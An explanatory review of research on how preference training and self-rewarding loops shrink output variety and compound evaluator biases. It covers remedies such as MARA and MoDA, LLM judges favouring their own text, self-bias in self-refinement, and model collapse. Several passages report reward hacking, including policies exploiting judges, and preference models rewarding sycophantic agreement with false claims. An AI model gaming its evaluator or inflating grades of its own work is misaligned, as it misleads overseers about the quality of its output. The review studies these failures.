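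Four small instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller training sets could move a model further from the human level. The median ratio for Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to that level, rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

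A trained model's outputs can also be more varied than its target. Small models trained from scratch on an artificial language produced outputs that were too varied when they had the least training data. On programming problems, two Qwen models were more varied than the human solutions before fine-tuning, and two Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

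The two studies are compatible because Springer and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compare one with the people whose answers it learned from. Fine-tuning on enough data brings a model's variety closer to that of the data, so answers from thousands of people can broaden a model that a uniform set of answers would narrow. But a ratio of 1 shows only that the model's answers vary as much as people's do, since a model that splits 40/60 where people split 60/40 also has a ratio of 1.

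### Which causes add up

Fine-tuning data and the evaluator affect different parts of the same formula. The data changes the reference model's probabilities, the evaluator's preferences change the rewards, and β controls how strongly those rewards count. Their effects on the odds multiply. Here is an invented example of the odds of a forgiveness plot over an equally good revenge plot, with β = 0.02:

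| Cause | Multiplies the odds by | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's starting preference | | 2 to 1 |
| Fine-tuning on stories that favour forgiveness | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Typicality bias with α = 0.02 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| An undeserved lead of 0.05 in the score | 12 | About 195 to 1 |

None of these effects is extreme alone. Correcting only the last one would still leave odds of 16 to 1.

The explanations conflict over equally rewarded outcomes. According to the formula, training to the optimum would preserve their original odds, while in Sinha and colleagues' equation the more common outcome becomes more likely relative to the others during training. The experiment with 1 and 2 and the one with 35 paths both support a drift during training, but they don't show what would happen if training reached the optimum.

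No experiment has divided the total loss of variety among all these causes. Olmo 3's stories lost most of their variety before any preference or reward training, so the fine-tuning data is more likely to be the main cause for that model family.

### Asking for several answers

A developer can try to recover variety without retraining the model. One method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model to list several responses with a probability for each. A user can then draw one according to those probabilities.

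Asking for a list of answers should work if the model still knows the alternatives but rarely gives them when asked for one answer. GPT-4o fits that description for opinion surveys, but this doesn't show whether stories requested as a list would be as good as stories requested one at a time.

Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for several different stories in one conversation, without asking for probabilities. The stories were more varied than those from separate requests, but less varied than the base models' stories. Asking a model to brainstorm ideas before writing didn't match the base models' variety either. Prompting is also less effective if training has damaged the model's ability to produce other views, as Dierking and colleagues observed.

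### Changing the training

Other remedies change the reward or the data. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which conditions a model on numbered roles and rewards each role for answering differently from the others. This table compares it with three methods that address particular causes described above:

| Method | Cause it addresses | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for rarer good responses (GX-Chen and colleagues) | The best policy preserves the reference model's imbalance | 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.88 with ordinary training | Held-out reward of 1.60, against 1.28 |
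| Inverse-probability correction (Sinha and colleagues) | Common outcomes reinforce themselves | Share of valid answers found rises from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 9.5% to 61% on three tasks | Only valid answers count |
| Numbered roles with a reward for difference (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | The usual reward gives no credit for variety | 40 shades of blue in 100 answers, against 18 before training | Average on general tests up 10.3 percentage points |
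| Annotated data (Springer and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data is narrow | About 85% of the gap to the base model closed for stories | A better trade-off with variety than ordinary fine-tuning |

The experiments use different models and tasks, so the table can't show which method is best.

### A bonus for rarer responses

GX-Chen and colleagues call their method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It leaves the reward unchanged for responses below a quality threshold. Among the responses that pass, it picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z, and gives every passing response y the reward

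r(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

In the 4-to-1 example, the rarer story gets a bonus of 0.02 × ln 4, or about 0.028, which makes the two stories equally likely at the optimum. The method also removes differences in score above the threshold, so stories that score 0.80 and 0.70 become equally likely if both pass. A developer has to accept this to get the variety. In the experiment with 1 and 2, the model learned to produce both numbers almost equally often in many of the MARA runs.

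The figures in the table come from training Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a preference model and a forward KL penalty. With a reverse KL penalty, the policy gave 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, which was more than ordinary training by only about the size of the statistical error. Neither version improved the average distance between embeddings by more than 0.001. Ordinary training had also removed little variety as measured by the count of distinct kinds, since the original model scored 4.01.

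On longer tasks, MARA could encourage a model to write longer or stranger responses. Every extra token lowers a response's probability under the reference model, so a longer response tends to get a larger bonus. A strange response that the evaluator wrongly passes would also get a larger bonus, because the reference model would rarely write it.

### Correcting for common outcomes

The inverse-probability figures come from HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid answers. In one task, the model proposes causal graphs that fit the results of an experiment. With the correction, the model found many more valid answers, but the gain depended on the settings. On the causal task, the share found ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% as the researchers changed the group size and the limit on how far they scaled up rare outcomes. The table shows the best of these results, and the worst was only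 slightly above ordinary GRPO's 16.0%.

Counting outcomes is easy in HypoSpace because two answers can be exactly the same graph. Sixteen stories will almost always be sixteen different texts, so a developer would need a judge to sort them into kinds before calculating how common each kind is. The policy could then exploit that judge, as the policy in Lee and colleagues' maths experiment did.

### Rewards for difference

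MoDA makes the policy answer each training prompt six times, with a different role number in the instructions each time. The numbers don't describe a personality, so the policy has to learn what each role should do. Each response can earn a reward for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. If the method used the average distance instead, one very unusual response could raise the reward for five that were nearly identical.

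A reward for difference is easy to exploit, because a response can differ from the rest by being irrelevant, malformed or in the wrong language. MoDA therefore gives this reward only to responses that pass a quality threshold for that prompt. To set the threshold, a preference model scores five responses from the original model. The threshold is

lowest score + c × (highest score − average score)

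where c is a chosen fraction. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and c is 0.5, the threshold is 3. This excludes the weakest responses but doesn't require an improvement on the original average. A separate part of the reward favours higher quality, and further penalties cover excessive length, a change of language and leaked role labels.

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports an average embedding distance of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest competing method, DivPO, which uses DPO to favour responses that are both unusual and good. Training rewarded that distance, so the number of shades of blue is more informative, though it comes from a single simple prompt. Prompting with random strings produced 16 shades, fewer than the untrained model. The general tests cover subjects such as school maths and factual knowledge, so better scores on them don't show that varied stories are still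 as good.

The variety depends on the role numbers, so a user can leave them out to get a single ordinary answer. This is useful for a model that must answer factual questions as well as suggest plots.

### Preserving variety with annotations

Springer and colleagues try to prevent fine-tuning from narrowing the range of subjects. During pretraining, they put a short annotation before each document, listing features such as its topic, main action and the people in it. The model therefore learns to produce a wide range of annotations as well as the text that follows them.

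Fine-tuning examples also have annotations, but the researchers exclude the annotation tokens from the training loss, so the model learns to write a good response for a given annotation without learning to imitate the narrow range of annotations in the fine-tuning data. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes an annotation, perhaps for a sea voyage or a family quarrel, and then a story that fits it.

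The 85% figure is for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Variety usually declines as models get larger, but under this method it increased. Excluding annotations from the loss doesn't fully protect them, because the same weights produce the annotations and the stories, so training on the stories can still change the annotations. The method also has to start during pretraining, so most developers who adapt an existing model can't use it. They can more easily broaden the fine-tuning data, if they can find enough good responses from different people.

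## How a bias can grow from round to round

A self-improvement loop repeats generation, scoring and training, so a small error in the evaluator can push the policy in the same direction many times. A bias compounds only if its growth comes from building on something carried over from earlier rounds, such as the policy's weights, the reference model, the training data or the evaluator.

Suppose 60% of a model's replies open with "Okay" after five rounds of training. If one round from the original model also produces 60%, the bias is large but did not grow over the other four rounds. If one round produces only 10%, most of the habit probably comes from building each round on the last. Developers need this comparison because a habit can also spread for other reasons, such as new prompts that make it more likely.

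In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, "Okay" spread to about 60% of replies within a single training run. This resembles growth from round to round, because each step of a run builds on the one before. But a run with a fixed evaluator and a fixed reference model would eventually settle at a best policy. Between rounds, developers may replace the reference model or retrain the evaluator, and either change can move that policy further from the original model.

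Model collapse, the loss of rare content when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output, can occur without a reward. A compounding bias, by contrast, can make a rare habit common.

### From 5% of outputs to 98%

Suppose a stylistic habit, such as ending on a rhetorical question, appears in 5% of a policy's outputs, so its odds are 1 to 19. If the evaluator scores these outputs just 0.07 higher and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, training to the optimum doubles the odds relative to the reference model, because e^(0.07/0.1) is about 2.

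If each round starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the new reference, the odds double every round, reaching 32 to 19 after five rounds. If the original model remains the reference, the optimum is 2 to 19 in every round.

| Rounds completed | Original reference model, constant preference | New reference model each round, constant preference | New reference model each round, growing preference |
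|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 30% | 77% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 46% | 98% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

With the original reference model, the policy pays for its whole change in every round, and beyond 9.5% any further increase costs more than it earns. A new reference model wipes out that charge, so the next doubling starts from zero distance. If the rewards stay the same, the policy after n rounds is

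π_n(y) = π_0(y) × e^(n × r(y)/β) / Z

Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end at the same policy as one run from the original model at β = 0.01. If we count only the change in the habit, the KL divergence between the start and end of each round is never above 0.06, but the final policy's divergence from the original is 2.85. A developer who looks only at the KL within each round would see nothing unusual.

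These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. If each round stops before that point, a habit can grow for several rounds even with a fixed reference model, though not past the optimum. With β close to zero, the optimum may be near 100%.

In the last column, the extra score the evaluator gives the habit grows by the same amount each round, so training multiplies the habit's odds by two, then four, then eight. Its share passes 98% after four rounds instead of ten. Keeping the original reference model only partly protects against a growing preference, since the shares would then match the third column. If repairs to the evaluator instead halve the extra score each round, the share never exceeds 17.4%, even with a new reference model every round.

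The evaluator also changes when a model grades itself. In the log-probability loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses, the current policy supplies both the reward and the reference model. The best new policy is the current one with every response's probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. At β = 1, odds of 2 to 1 between two responses become 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1. This reward amplifies whatever is already common, so a response at odds of 1 to 19 against another would fall to 1 to 361 after one round.

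### The self-rewarding algorithm

Yuan and colleagues built an early and influential loop of this kind in 2024, using written grades instead of log probabilities. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the gradings, and the researchers kept those whose rankings agreed with people's. Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
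2. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy grades each response out of five. It does this three times, and the algorithm averages the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The grading prompt adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The fourth point also requires a response clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, so the prompt itself rewards a certain style.

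| Measure | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

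Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and later models beat a fine-tuned baseline by larger margins. The small losses on tests with answer keys need not be a sign of bias. The researchers suggest that their training prompts had little to do with the skills those tests measure.

The growth in response length is the most likely sign of compounding. Responses grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, although the grading prompt allows the fifth point only for responses without extraneous information. But the second round used 6,942 preference pairs and the first only 3,964, which could explain the faster growth. Restarting the second round from the original model would have been a fairer test. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rate, and they leave open whether reward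 hacking occurred.

The policy also became a slightly better judge. Training on grading examples had raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of the loop added only 3 points. Agreement is an average over many kinds of comparison, so it can improve while a particular bias, such as a preference for length, gets worse. The loop also relied on an outside model, since Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints determined when each round should stop.

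Later variants tried to control length and improve the judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which also trains the policy to judge, adds a length control with a threshold that can be raised to produce shorter responses. Filtering out responses longer than 2,500 instead lowered the win rate, even after correcting for length. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instructs the judge to ignore length, order and the assistants' names. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the loop to maths and has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

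*Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes further variants that make the model's rewards more consistent, including from one round to the next. Greater consistency removes random grading errors, but it does not correct a systematic bias, such as a judge always preferring longer answers.

### When a judge prefers its own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own or similar text higher than the quality warrants. A judge may also pick its own answers often because they are better. If people prefer model A's answers to model B's 70% of the time, and A picks its own 80% of the time, only the extra ten points suggest self-preference.

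Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found evidence of self-preference without human ratings. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other two and by people. Suppose model A gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than B's, while B gives its own a 55% chance of being better than A's. If the two models agreed about quality, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models. This shows that the models' judgements differ in their own favour, but not how much of the error comes from each model.

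Panickssery and colleagues also asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, or on unrelated tasks such as comparing length, and found that self-preference rose with recognition. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to choose whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was wrong. There was no clear effect on the other set, or for Llama 2. The researchers say the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

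Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 89% of the choices made by Llama 2, the weakest judge, compared with 25% for GPT-4. The researchers therefore averaged the results from both orders.

Self-preference affects training in a self-rewarding loop only if the judge gives a larger bonus to responses that are more typical of its own style. Each round then makes the policy's outputs more typical still. An equal bonus has no effect because the policy writes all four responses to a prompt, so their ranking stays the same. The risk is greater in a loop that compares the policy's responses with text by people or other models, because only the policy's responses get the bonus.

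### Self-correction without training

A model can judge its own work less and less accurately even if its weights never change. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, keeping the revision only if it scores the new version higher. The paper defines self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its output and the true score.

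In the main experiment, models translated text into English and marked their own translations from −25 to 0, losing one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba per model, before and after ten refinements:

| Model | Self-bias before refinement | After ten refinements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

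The student found no measurable improvement in quality. Fluency did improve on an automatic measure, so the models may have mistaken smoother English for a more accurate translation.

One sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's version described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. After two refinements that mostly changed the wording, GPT-4 raised the score it gave this version from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

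Part of the growth comes from keeping the version with the highest score, which, as in best-of-n sampling, is often one that the judge overestimated. With 11 versions of equal quality and normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 1.59 standard deviations too high. Self-bias would therefore appear to grow even if the judge did not favour its own work.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model used its own scores to pick the best of several translations, as in one stage of a self-rewarding loop. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, self-bias rose from 8.75 for a single translation to 20.9 for the best of 32.

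Selection can't explain the bias that was present before any refinement. Another test makes general leniency towards translations a less likely explanation for GPT-4 and Gemini. Both marked translations from a separate system too harshly on average, compared with an automatic quality score. After they paraphrased those translations, their marks became more generous relative to quality. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a drop in quality that the models mistook for an improvement.

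Feedback from a separate evaluator with access to a correct translation reduced the bias and improved the translations. The bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after about five refinements, while that of the smaller models grew steadily.

Once refinement ends, the model starts the next prompt with the same weights, so the inflated scores don't carry over. They can affect later rounds if developers train on the outputs the model selected.

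### What a chain of learners converges to

Researchers studied repeated learning from generated data long before language models were trained this way. In iterated learning, a model of how languages change, each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers a rule that could have produced them, and writes examples for the next.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assume that every learner starts with the same prior, which is the probability it gives each possible rule before seeing any examples. Each learner updates this prior using Bayes' theorem, then picks a rule at random from the updated probabilities, called the posterior. The paper also assumes that learners know how rules produce examples and that the chain of learners can't get permanently stuck on any rule.

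Under these assumptions, the probability that a learner uses a given rule converges to its prior probability, whatever examples began the chain. Write h for a rule and d for the examples. If the previous learner's rule follows the prior, the probability that the next learner picks h is

Σ_d P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

The chain therefore stays at the prior once it reaches it. It gets there from any starting point, by a standard theorem about such chains. Giving each learner more examples slows the process but doesn't change where it ends.

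Suppose there are two writing styles, A and B, and each learner sees one text. Writers produce a text in their own style 90% of the time. The prior probability of A is 60%. If the first writer uses B, the chance that a later learner uses A is 22% after one generation, 54% after five and 59% after ten. If the first writer uses A, the chance falls towards 60%. Repeated learning can therefore weaken a habit as well as strengthen it.

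Learners that always choose the most probable rule behave differently:

| Prior probability of A | Long-run share of A if learners sample | Long-run share of A if learners choose the most probable style |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% |

With a 95% prior for A, a learner chooses A even after seeing a B-type text, so the chain exaggerates the bias. With a 60% prior, a single text determines the choice, and the chain keeps switching between styles. Griffiths and Kalish say the outcome for these learners depends on the prior and on how much information passes between generations.

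Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to language models. The prior consists of the initial model's knowledge and its instructions, and each generation chooses the most probable rule. They add a filtering stage that uses feedback to exclude rules that fail at the task. According to their main proposition, after enough generations the learners settle on one rule whose prior probability is a local maximum among the rules that pass the filter.

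The proposition is too strong as stated. In the example with a 60% prior, the learners choose the most probable style but never settle on one. The proposition does describe what happens when the prior is strong relative to the examples, as with the 95% prior.

Ren and colleagues also point out that the process can remove good alternatives. If two plots both pass the filter, the chain can lose the second even if its prior probability is only slightly lower than the first's. They suggest stopping early or adding examples of the second plot. An evaluator used as the filter can't remove a bad habit that it scores highly.

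The theory fits a loop best when every generation starts from the same model. For this reason, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, fine-tune the same base model in each generation, so that only the data carries over. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, each model starts from the previous one, so the theory's prior changes every round. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that self-rewarding doesn't fit their assumptions directly because the model also evaluates responses. They suggest treating the evaluations as part of the data that passes between generations.

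### Fewer alternatives in the next round

As a habit spreads, it also changes what the next round can learn. Suppose the policy writes four responses to each prompt, as in the self-rewarding algorithm, and each response independently has the same chance of containing the habit. When 5% of responses contain it, 19% of the groups of four include responses both with and without it. At 63%, this share rises to 83%, so the evaluator can reward the habit in most groups. At 98%, only 7% of groups include both kinds of response.

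The habit then stops spreading because almost all responses already have it. They can still differ in other features, so training begins to favour whatever else the evaluator overrates. If developers retrain a preference model on these responses, the data will include few examples without the habit and little evidence about whether people would prefer them. Reward hacking can therefore cause mode collapse, which can make the original error harder to detect and correct.

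Correcting the evaluator may not remove the habit. Suppose that after ten rounds developers change the evaluator so that it neither rewards nor penalises the habit. If the latest policy is also the reference model, the habit's optimal share stays at 98%, because changing it would neither raise the score nor reduce the penalty. An evaluator that penalised the habit enough to halve its odds each round would need ten more rounds to bring the share back to 5%. If the original model were the reference, one round of training to the optimum with the neutral evaluator would return the share to 5%, but the KL penalty would also pull the policy away from any real improvements it had accumulated.

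## Does bias compound in practice?

In the earlier example, a habit grew from 5% of outputs to 98% because every round doubled its odds. For a bias to compound like this in a real loop, four things have to be true:

1. The evaluator favours some trait by more than the trait is worth.
2. Training on the evaluator's scores makes the trait more common.
3. The next round inherits the shift and extends it.
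4. Nothing from outside the loop, such as fresh human judgements or human-written text, pushes the trait back.

The first two premises have good support. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, preference models often scored agreement with a false claim higher than a correction, and in Baldo and colleagues' counselling run, "Okay" spread to about 60% of replies. Whether the last two premises hold depends much more on how developers build the loop.

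### How an evaluator can learn a bias from the policy

An evaluator that starts without a bias can learn one from the answers it is trained on. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies policies whose better answers also tend to carry an irrelevant trait, such as promoting a brand. People who compare the answers choose the better ones, which usually have the trait, so a preference model trained on their choices learns to reward the trait too. The trait then becomes more common when developers optimise a policy against that model.

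The trait also spread when Hahm and colleagues selected answers with public preference models that did not favour it, because the better answers still contained it. It did not spread when answers with and without it were about equally good. A fair evaluator can therefore amplify a bias if the policy's best work contains it, so the first premise is stronger than necessary. The researchers deliberately created the link between trait and quality, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links.

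### Three experiments on repeated training

Three projects tested the third premise by training models on their own output for several rounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used a small seed dataset to give models a trait, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) followed a gender bias through repeated training on biographies. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, a property they call compositionality.

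| Experiment | Models | Rounds | Trait | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, chat replies | Qwen3-4B and others | Up to 20 | Seven, including sycophancy and superstition | None | Mostly steady or falling |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | Four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | At least 4 | Three, including harmful advice | None | Rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in 12 of 270 runs |
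| Roe and colleagues, preference pairs | Qwen3-4B | At least 4 | Four, including misanthropy | A fixed preference for the newest model's text | Often rose, sometimes to an extreme, if training continued from the latest model |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | Gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies | None | From 13.2 points to between 13.5 and 19.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B | 10 | Compositionality | None in the main test | Rose to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 |

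### Planted traits

In the tests with chat replies and documents, every round restarted from the original model, so a trait could pass to the next round only through the text. Traits rarely grew, and their growth was easily disrupted. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets made traits last longer but didn't make them grow.

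"Mostly idempotent" therefore fits the runs in which a trait held steady, but not those in which it faded, nor the preference-pair runs. In the preference-pair runs, Roe and colleagues used DPO with text from the latest model as the preferred response and text from the original model as the rejected one. They labeled the pairs without an evaluator, on the assumption that people prefer whatever the newest model writes, which builds the first two premises into the experiment. Traits often grew from round to round when training continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original.

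Restarting protected these models only because each round of training was limited. If DPO reached its optimum, a restarted model's shift in log-odds away from the original would be 1/β times the previous model's shift. At β = 0.1, if one round raised a trait's odds by 20%, the next would multiply the original odds by 1.2^10, or about 6. Roe and colleagues did see growth after restarts in one configuration, with a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed constant through each round, but the trait stopped growing after the second round.

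The runs that continued from the latest model also used it as the new reference model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of inheriting the weights from that of resetting the KL penalty.

Extreme traits often damaged the text. The most superstitious chat model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and some preference-trained models wrote very short, repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues suggest that this loss of coherence naturally limits a trait's growth, but the limit is unreliable, because coherence stayed high in most of the preference-pair runs in which superstition grew. In those runs, the model's choice of words also became less predictable at first, so a bias can grow before any sign of mode collapse appears.

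### A gender bias across five rounds

Proskurina and colleagues first trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then replaced these with biographies the model generated. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other, it was given three real examples and wrote a whole new one.

To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared accuracy on men's and women's biographies. This table shows the typical size of that difference (the root mean square over all professions), in percentage points:

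| Training text and starting point | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, continuing from the latest model | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | Not reported |
| Continued openings, restarting each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Continued openings, continuing from the latest model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
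| Whole biographies, restarting each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Whole biographies, continuing from the latest model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

Training on the model's own text widened the gap by about 3 to 4 points in the first round in all four versions, while more training on human text did not. This is good evidence that synthetic text increased the bias, but compounding requires further growth after round 1. From round 1 to round 5, the gap changed by +0.4, +3.5, +2.5 and −2.9 points in the four versions. The later growth could be noise, because the gap sometimes changed by more than 4 points between neighbouring rounds and the results don't include a measure of variation between repeated runs.

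Some individual professions show a clearer trend. When the model continued openings and kept its weights, the gap in recognising nurses grew from 9 points in women's favour to 43. But in the same run, the gap for fashion models switched from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's between rounds 4 and 5.

A second bias test, SoFA, measures how much the probability of stereotyped statements varies with the group they mention. With continued openings, the SoFA score rose every round, from 0.51 to 1.02, when training continued from the latest model. With restarts, it rose to 0.66 in the first round and was still 0.66 in the fifth. This is the paper's best evidence for compounding, but the test lacked a comparison with repeated training on human text. That comparison matters because another measure of bias, the difference in how probable the model finds men's and women's biographies,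 grew almost as much with human text.

The falling gap in the last row of the table may not be an improvement. Accuracy at choosing professions fell from 79% to 72% over those rounds, and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell to about the level of guessing. A model that is worse at identifying professions has less room to be more accurate for one gender than the other.

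### Whether the experiments disagree

Guo and colleagues also restarted from the base model every round, yet compositionality rose and then fell over ten rounds. This happened even when the first dataset had perfectly regular grammar, so the removal of irregular text does not fully explain the early rise. Regular word forms became steadily more common under the same procedure.

These findings are compatible with those of Roe and colleagues, because the two groups measured different kinds of traits. In iterated learning, a chain that restarts every round moves towards the learners' shared prior. A model's preference for regular grammar comes from its own learning, so repeated training can strengthen it. A planted persona is not part of the original model, so restarting should make it fade. Training on more examples slows this movement towards the prior, which could explain why a persona trained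 on large datasets lasted 20 rounds.

The experiments also used different amounts of text. Guo and colleagues used 50,000 passages per round, while the chat tests used at most about a thousand examples. None of the three experiments used a learned evaluator to score responses for training, apart from a filter that Guo and colleagues tested separately. They therefore show what happens when text or weights carry over between rounds, but not how a biased judge would behave over many rounds. Yuan and colleagues did use a judge in their self-rewarding loop, but they did not compare the loop with a restarted version.

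### Retraining the evaluator

Hahm and colleagues tested the fourth premise by retraining the preference model. In each round, they ranked new answers from the best policy so far, added the rankings to the earlier data and trained a new preference model. They then retrained the policy from its starting point. The irrelevant trait spread quickly in the early rounds. By the fifth round, retraining had largely suppressed its growth, but the policy's quality also improved less.

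The trait lost its advantage because nearly all the new answers had it, so comparisons between them diluted the earlier data that had wrongly favoured it. The preference model did not learn from these comparisons to penalise the trait.

Restarting the policy was probably essential, because a neutral evaluator can leave in place a habit the policy has already learned. Wolf and colleagues also found less overoptimisation after repeated retraining, so the correction isn't limited to planted traits. But both experiments depended on new judgements in every round, which a model that grades itself doesn't get.

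### Keeping human text in the data

A loop can lose variety even without an evaluator. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result from Shumailov and colleagues (2024). Suppose the model is a normal distribution, and each generation fits a new one to a finite sample from the last. If no earlier data is kept, the variance eventually falls to zero and rare values disappear.

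The variance tends to shrink even though each estimate of it is correct on average, because the errors multiply across generations and don't cancel. If the variance falls by 20% in one generation and rises by 20% in the next, it ends at 96% of its original value. The typical variance halves in about 140 generations with 200 samples per generation, and in about six with ten samples.

Later work by Kazdan and colleagues, which Qiao and colleagues also restate, kept the original data and added each new batch to it. The expected variance then settles at this fraction of its original value:

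sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

The fraction of variety that survives is 99.2% with 200 samples per generation and 84% with ten. Variety survives because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so its errors have less effect.

Neither result involves choosing between outputs. Qiao and colleagues add a filter that keeps only the samples closest to a favoured target. They prove that the variance then falls to zero, even if all the earlier data stays in the pool, and that the average moves to the target. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their proof uses normal distributions and a filter with a single target, while a real judge may favour several kinds of response.

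The paper focuses mainly on institutions such as hospitals and banks, which can't pool their records. A filter based on one hospital's patients may discard realistic examples of patients that the hospital rarely sees. The paper proposes building a shared reference from several institutions without exchanging the raw data, and reports that this reduced the loss of diversity.

Human text can also limit the spread of a favoured habit, but its share of the data matters. Suppose 5% of human texts contain the habit, each model reproduces the mix in its training data exactly, and the filter doubles the habit's odds in every new batch:

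| Training data | Share with the habit after 10 rounds | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| The latest filtered batch only | 98% | 100% |
| Human text plus every filtered batch so far, all the same size | 22% | 100%, but it takes over 60 rounds to reach half |
| Half human text, half the latest filtered batch | 16% | 17% |

Accumulating data prevents ordinary model collapse but only delays a bias that the filter favours. As each round adds model outputs to the pool, the influence of human text keeps shrinking, and after ten rounds it makes up only one eleventh of the data. A fixed share of human text in each round's training data continues to counteract the bias.

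### Human selection when models share data

People can select the outputs in place of the biased filter. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, cite earlier work showing that when a single model trains in each round on the outputs people select, its outputs move towards those people most prefer. Human selection will therefore remove a habit that people dislike, but it will increase flattery if they like it.

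Zhang and colleagues then prove that two models training on each other's output settle into a stable state if both use enough real data. They assume, among other things, that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. Even in a stable state, human selection may not help, and it can backfire in two ways.

In an experiment with two image generators, the first model's users preferred warm colours and the second's preferred cool ones. The researchers increased the share of human-selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This made its images suit its users better when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the second model. Above 30%, the additional selected images could make the first model worse, because many came from the second model, which was learning to make cool images.

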